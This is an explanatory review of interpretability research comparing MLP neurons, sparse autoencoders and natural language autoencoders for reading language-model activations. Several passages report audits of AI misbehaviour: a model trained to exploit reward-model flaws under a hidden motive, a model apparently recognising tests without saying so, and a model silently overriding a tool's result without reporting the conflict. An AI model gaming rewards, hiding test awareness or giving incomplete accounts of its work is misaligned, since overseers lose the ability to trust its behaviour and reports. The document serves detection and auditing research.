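Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require choosing a concept, as a probe does, or training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A latent's contribution to a reconstruction has the same form, its value times its decoder direction. Apart from any bias, the neurons' contributions add up to exactly what the layer adds, so there is no reconstruction error. The neurons also stay the same when an autoencoder is retrained.

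Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed impossible to read. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that they are in his October 2026 essay. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

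Cammarata also challenges the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neurons are hard to interpret because networks have too few of them and so mix concepts together. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, this should not have helped, because the retrained model had no more neurons than the original. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated ones.

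He proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the apparent mixtures that remain. In this process, a neuron gradually starts responding to related cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic.

The 90 per cent figure is rough, as Cammarata stresses. It depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function. If "related to the Titanic" includes steam engines and sea voyages in general, more neurons will count as having one. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since a generous labeller can find a theme for almost any latent.

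The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This leaves 320 active neurons per layer, compared with the 50 to 150 active latents that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for an SAE. However, the neuron test removed activations in every layer at once, which is much more demanding than the usual SAE test of replacing activations at a single layer.

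Tigges and colleagues then looked at what makes each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
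- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is fairly easy with random text, since a vague description such as "sport" would rule out most of it. The simulation test is more impressive because it connects the description to the neuron's effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, and the team acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic.

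Shone and Dunlap approached the same question by examining a neuron's output. They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic's researchers developed to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Jacobians measure how small changes in one layer affect a later one. The lens averages them over many token positions to produce one linear map per layer, as the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes. Applying this map to a neuron's output vector shows which words the neuron pushes the model towards.

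With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" after a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output is the same in both cases.

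That finding concerns what a neuron promotes at once, so the figure doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons stand for a single concept. A neuron could promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and it would still pass on every input. A tool that lists the words a neuron promotes most could also miss weaker contributions to other concepts.

Arora, Wu and colleagues had already compared neurons with SAEs in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced which components of a model produce a particular output and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs. This removes one of the main practical arguments for training an SAE, at least for MLP layers.

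### How many neurons does a model need?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, questions how far the Goodfire sparsity result generalises. The study tested 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons, across all layers, each model had to keep for each token.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token |
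|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent) but a larger number of them. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when one counts the neurons in its shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token and that they had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12 per cent.

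Individual neurons can still be readable when the count is high, but a complete account of one token could then require hundreds of thousands of short descriptions, even if every description were correct. Computation may also be spread over many neurons in ways that their separate descriptions don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

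An SAE could still help by grouping these contributions into fewer units. Researchers can also train one on attention outputs or the residual stream, which have no neurons to interpret. Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' outputs could still overlap in the residual stream, because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions.

The neuron results weaken the case for SAEs most on tasks where either a neuron or a latent could work. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on practical tasks, which required no dictionary. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as latents do. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

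### Describing an activation in words

A neuron or a latent becomes an explanation only after someone has labelled it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which encodes activations as text. Its verbaliser writes a description of an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

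Nobody can directly check whether a description is correct, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this is why the method has a second part, which reconstructs the activation from the description. Researchers can then at least measure whether the description contains enough information to recover the original vector.

Both parts begin as copies of the language model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training then has two stages:

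1. Another model summarises pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a smaller squared error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them.

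The second stage uses reinforcement learning because the verbaliser samples its words, and gradients can't pass through that random choice. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable. When the team skipped the first stage, some descriptions became garbled even as FVE improved.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives about 0.77 for an SAE with 16.8 million latents, 128 of them active. Because the models and layers differ, these figures don't show which method reconstructs better, but a few paragraphs of text come surprisingly close to the SAE's figure.

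### What the descriptions found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs and SAEs by asking an AI agent to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The training texts for this version included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 of these flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate.

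Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success rate in any configuration. They revealed individual habits, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the hidden motive that linked them. This weakens the argument that SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts, since the motive was an unknown concept.

The comparison wasn't quite equal. Neither the NLA nor the SAE trained on the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had trained on them, so its initial weights already contained the relevant knowledge. In earlier work, agents did succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. Starting from a copy is legitimate, since an auditor would normally have the model's weights, but the result may be due more to this head start than to any advantage of sentences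 over sparse codes.

Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the reward model. NLAs also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, where a query for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Nor did NLAs significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

In real audits, NLAs were useful for generating hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

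The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned it. The same method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The method flags a transcript if the description of even one of 50 sampled tokens suggests awareness. This threshold is arbitrary, so the percentages are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognised tests.

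### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as training improved the reconstruction. The descriptions were more reliable about the general theme than about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

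A false detail can help the reconstructor if it points to the right topic. In principle, reconstruction could be perfect even if every description were false. Suppose texts about dogs produce the activation (1, 0) and texts about cats produce (0, 1). If the verbaliser always writes "cats" for dogs and "dogs" for cats, the reconstructor can still recover each activation exactly by learning to reverse the swap.

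Starting from accurate summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the training objective doesn't prevent it. The team checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. These tests wouldn't detect the swap, because translating "cats" into French keeps the same wrong meaning. We could catch the swap by comparing descriptions with the original text, but there is no text to check for a claim such as "the model suspects a test".

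The description could also quote the input. The reconstructor is most of a language model, so it could process the quotation and arrive at a similar activation, even if the description didn't explain what the model was doing. Some descriptions did quote the input, but they couldn't reproduce all of it because the inputs in training were longer than the descriptions.

In an SAE, errors of this kind usually come from the labels. Reconstruction depends only on the latent values and the dictionary, so replacing every label with nonsense would leave FVE unchanged. In an NLA, the words are at least part of what training tests. The team found that deleting individual true claims generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

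An SAE's reconstruction is easier to analyze, however, because we can calculate exactly what each latent contributes. In a written description, a sentence's effect on the reconstructor can depend on all the other sentences. But a description can express a relation between concepts, such as the link between chocolate and the reward model, whereas an SAE is limited to the concepts in its dictionary.

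For both kinds of autoencoder, then, accurate reconstruction isn't enough to show that an explanation is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations with interventions. In one poem, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. This supports the claim that it had planned the rhyme, but doesn't confirm the rest of the description.

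### Where researchers still use SAEs

One current use of SAEs is to check what NLAs suggest. In a test during the Opus 4.6 audit, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, but they didn't give a causal account. The team got one from attribution graphs, which estimate how latents influence one another and the output. A latent for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

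Researchers also still use SAEs for exploration. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built a tool that arranges the labels of 36,864 latents from a small language model on a map. Users can start with broad groups, such as punctuation, and zoom in on rare latents, such as one for dashes and list markers. The map groups latents by the wording of their labels, so any mistakes in the labels also affect the map. Each label is based on only the latent's 16 strongest examples. The only evidence that the tool is useful is one case study.

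Researchers are also still developing SAEs. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presents preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs and calls SAEs "a valuable tool". The Qwen team released its collection of SAEs that year.

But the goal that originally motivated much of this work, to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, has lost priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that this had historically been the main focus of Anthropic's team. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards monitoring misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction. SAEs can help with such investigations, as the tool-call case shows. They no longer have to list all of a model's features to be worth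 using, but they have to compete with probes, neurons and written descriptions on each task.
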